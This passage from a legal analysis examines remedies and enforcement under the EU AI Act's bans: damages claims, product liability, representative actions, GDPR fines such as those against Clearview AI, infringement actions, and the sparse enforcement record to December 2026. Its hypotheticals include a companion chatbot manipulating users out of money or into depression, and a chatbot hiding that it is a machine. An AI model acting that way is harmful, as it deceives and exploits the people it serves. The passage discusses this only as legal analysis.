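The Court's later cases differ on whether individuals can claim compensation for breaches of EU rules. In *JP* (2022), a man blamed his illness on polluted air in Paris and sought compensation from the French state. The Court held that the EU's limits on air pollution protected public health in general and gave individuals no right to damages from the state. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), it held that the rules on approving vehicles also protected individual buyers. A buyer whose diesel car contained an illegal device that weakened its emission controls was therefore entitled to compensation from the manufacturer if the device had caused the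 buyer damage.

The lawmakers' appeal to rights helps answer a company that compares Article 5 with the pollution limits and argues that it protects only society. Recital 28 explains the bans by reference to the Charter rights of individuals, and most of the bans describe something a company does to a particular person. An applicant rejected because of a banned emotion scan is much more like the buyer of the car than like one resident among millions breathing the same air. It would be strange if product law could protect the buyer from financial loss but could not protect the applicant from a practice banned in the name of her dignity.

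Winning damages would still be hard. National law mostly decides what a claimant must prove, and the company usually holds the evidence. In 2022, the Commission proposed a directive to make claims about AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and medically recognised psychological harm, so it could help a user whom a companion chatbot drove into depression. It does not compensate for discrimination or a breach of privacy alone, so it would not help a tenant who was refused a flat.

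People shown in sexual images often have remedies that predate the bans. According to recital 16 of the Digital Omnibus, the new bans leave intact national claims that protect a person's image, privacy and dignity. A woman who discovers a fake nude of herself may find it easier to bring one of these claims against the man who made it than to sue the app's provider under the Act.

Approved organisations can also seek an injunction or compensation on behalf of many consumers, because Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws covered by the EU's directive on representative actions. This would suit users of the companion app who each lost money to the same manipulative messages. But the directive covers traders that harm consumers, so it does not help employees whose boss scans their faces, and it generally does not help residents scored by their city.

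### Data protection authorities

So far, data protection law has been more effective than the AI Act against practices that Article 5 now bans. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database by scraping billions of photographs from the internet. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. In 2022, the Hungarian authority fined a bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse customers' emotions in recorded calls, which the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition would not even cover because the customers were not employees.

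The GDPR also gives a person with a complaint a stronger position. If the authority does not deal with her complaint or tell her about its progress within three months, she can take it to court. She can also claim compensation from the company for distress as well as financial loss. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), about a postal company that had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings, the Court held that claimants must prove they suffered some damage, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness.

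This is close to what one would expect of a rights-based system, and it makes the weak right to complain in Article 85 harder to justify. The lawmakers had already written a stronger one in 2016. The argument against a stronger right is that many data protection authorities have more complaints than they can handle, and that a market surveillance authority free to choose its cases may do more good by pursuing the most harmful systems. That is a fair reason not to investigate every complaint in depth, but complainants should still get an answer.

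But data protection law cannot replace the bans. It mainly regulates those who decide how and why to process personal data. A company that sells scoring software to cities without handling residents' data may escape most of the law's duties, but Article 5 forbids selling such software as well as using it. Fines also achieve little against a company that has no assets in Europe. Clearview disputed that the GDPR applied to it, and the Dutch authority complained that earlier fines had not changed its behaviour. The AI Act's larger fines would face the same problem.

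### Action against a member state

If the problem is a national law rather than one city's software, the Commission can bring an infringement action. It first sends the government a formal letter, then an opinion that sets a deadline, and then goes to the Court of Justice. A breach of the AI Act is enough, so the Commission does not have to meet the higher threshold for Article 2 TEU.

Nobody can force the Commission to sue a member state. In *Star Fruit* (1989), a banana trader wanted it to sue France over import rules, and the Court held that individuals cannot challenge the Commission's discretion over whether to bring such cases. The Commission may have political reasons to wait, and the procedure is slow. *Commission v Hungary* took about three years and four months from application to judgment. If a state disobeys a judgment, the Commission normally has to go back to the Court to obtain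 financial penalties.

The Court can act faster when the harm is urgent. In 2021, it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an interim order about the disciplining of judges. A similar interim order could stop police from using live facial recognition at a protest next month, whereas a final judgment would come too late.

People harmed by such a law can also claim damages from the state in a national court. Under the Court's case law since *Francovich* (1991), they must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives them rights, and a direct link between the breach and their loss. A state that openly authorised a banned practice would struggle to deny that its breach was serious. The claimants would still have to persuade the court that Article 5 gives them rights, as in a claim against a company.

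### The record to December 2026

As of early December 2026, authorities do not appear to have announced any fines under Article 5, 22 months after the first bans took effect and 16 months after the rules on fines did. The Commission does not appear to have brought an infringement action over the bans either.

It is unclear how many of the 27 member states have an authority that could impose a fine. Member states were still designating authorities in May 2026, nine months after the deadline. Recital 2 of the Digital Omnibus cites the "delayed establishment of the governance" at national level as one reason for simplifying the Act.

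Denmark has gone further in enforcing the bans than most of the evidence from elsewhere would suggest. On 26 February 2025, less than four weeks after the bans began to apply, the digital minister presented a bill naming the three Danish authorities (Olsen, *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, 2025). In September 2026, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced that it had completed its first checks for prohibited practices, in telemarketing among other sectors (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing is a sensible place to start, because the Commission's examples of banned practices include a call centre that tracks its employees' emotions.

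Even Denmark's system had gaps. The newspaper report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., August 2026) found that the country still had no national supervisor or complaints route for what appear to be the Act's transparency rules. A Dane could therefore complain about a manipulative chatbot, but perhaps not about one that failed to disclose that it was a machine.

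Figures on staff are scarce. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the Brussels unit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. That unit doesn't enforce the bans, but its size gives an idea of the scale. In recital 29, the lawmakers ask the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent experts, without naming a number or a budget. Member states must report on their authorities' resources every two years, but the reports go to the Commission and a board of national representatives, not to the public.

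The lack of fines may mean that companies withdrew the worst systems before anyone investigated them, which would be a success. Authorities may also have settled cases informally or left them to data protection law. But it seems unlikely that everybody complies, since most of the popular nudification websites were still accessible the day after the ban on them took effect. By comparison, the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million under the GDPR in January 2019, less than eight months after the regulation began to apply, but that authority had already existed for 40 years.

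Better evidence should be available soon, because market surveillance authorities must report to the Commission every year the prohibited practices they found and the action they took, and member states must report their fines each year. The AI Office must publish its decisions and name the companies. But the Act does not expressly require anyone to publish the national reports, so a city that switches off a banned scoring system after a call from the authority may never appear in the public record.
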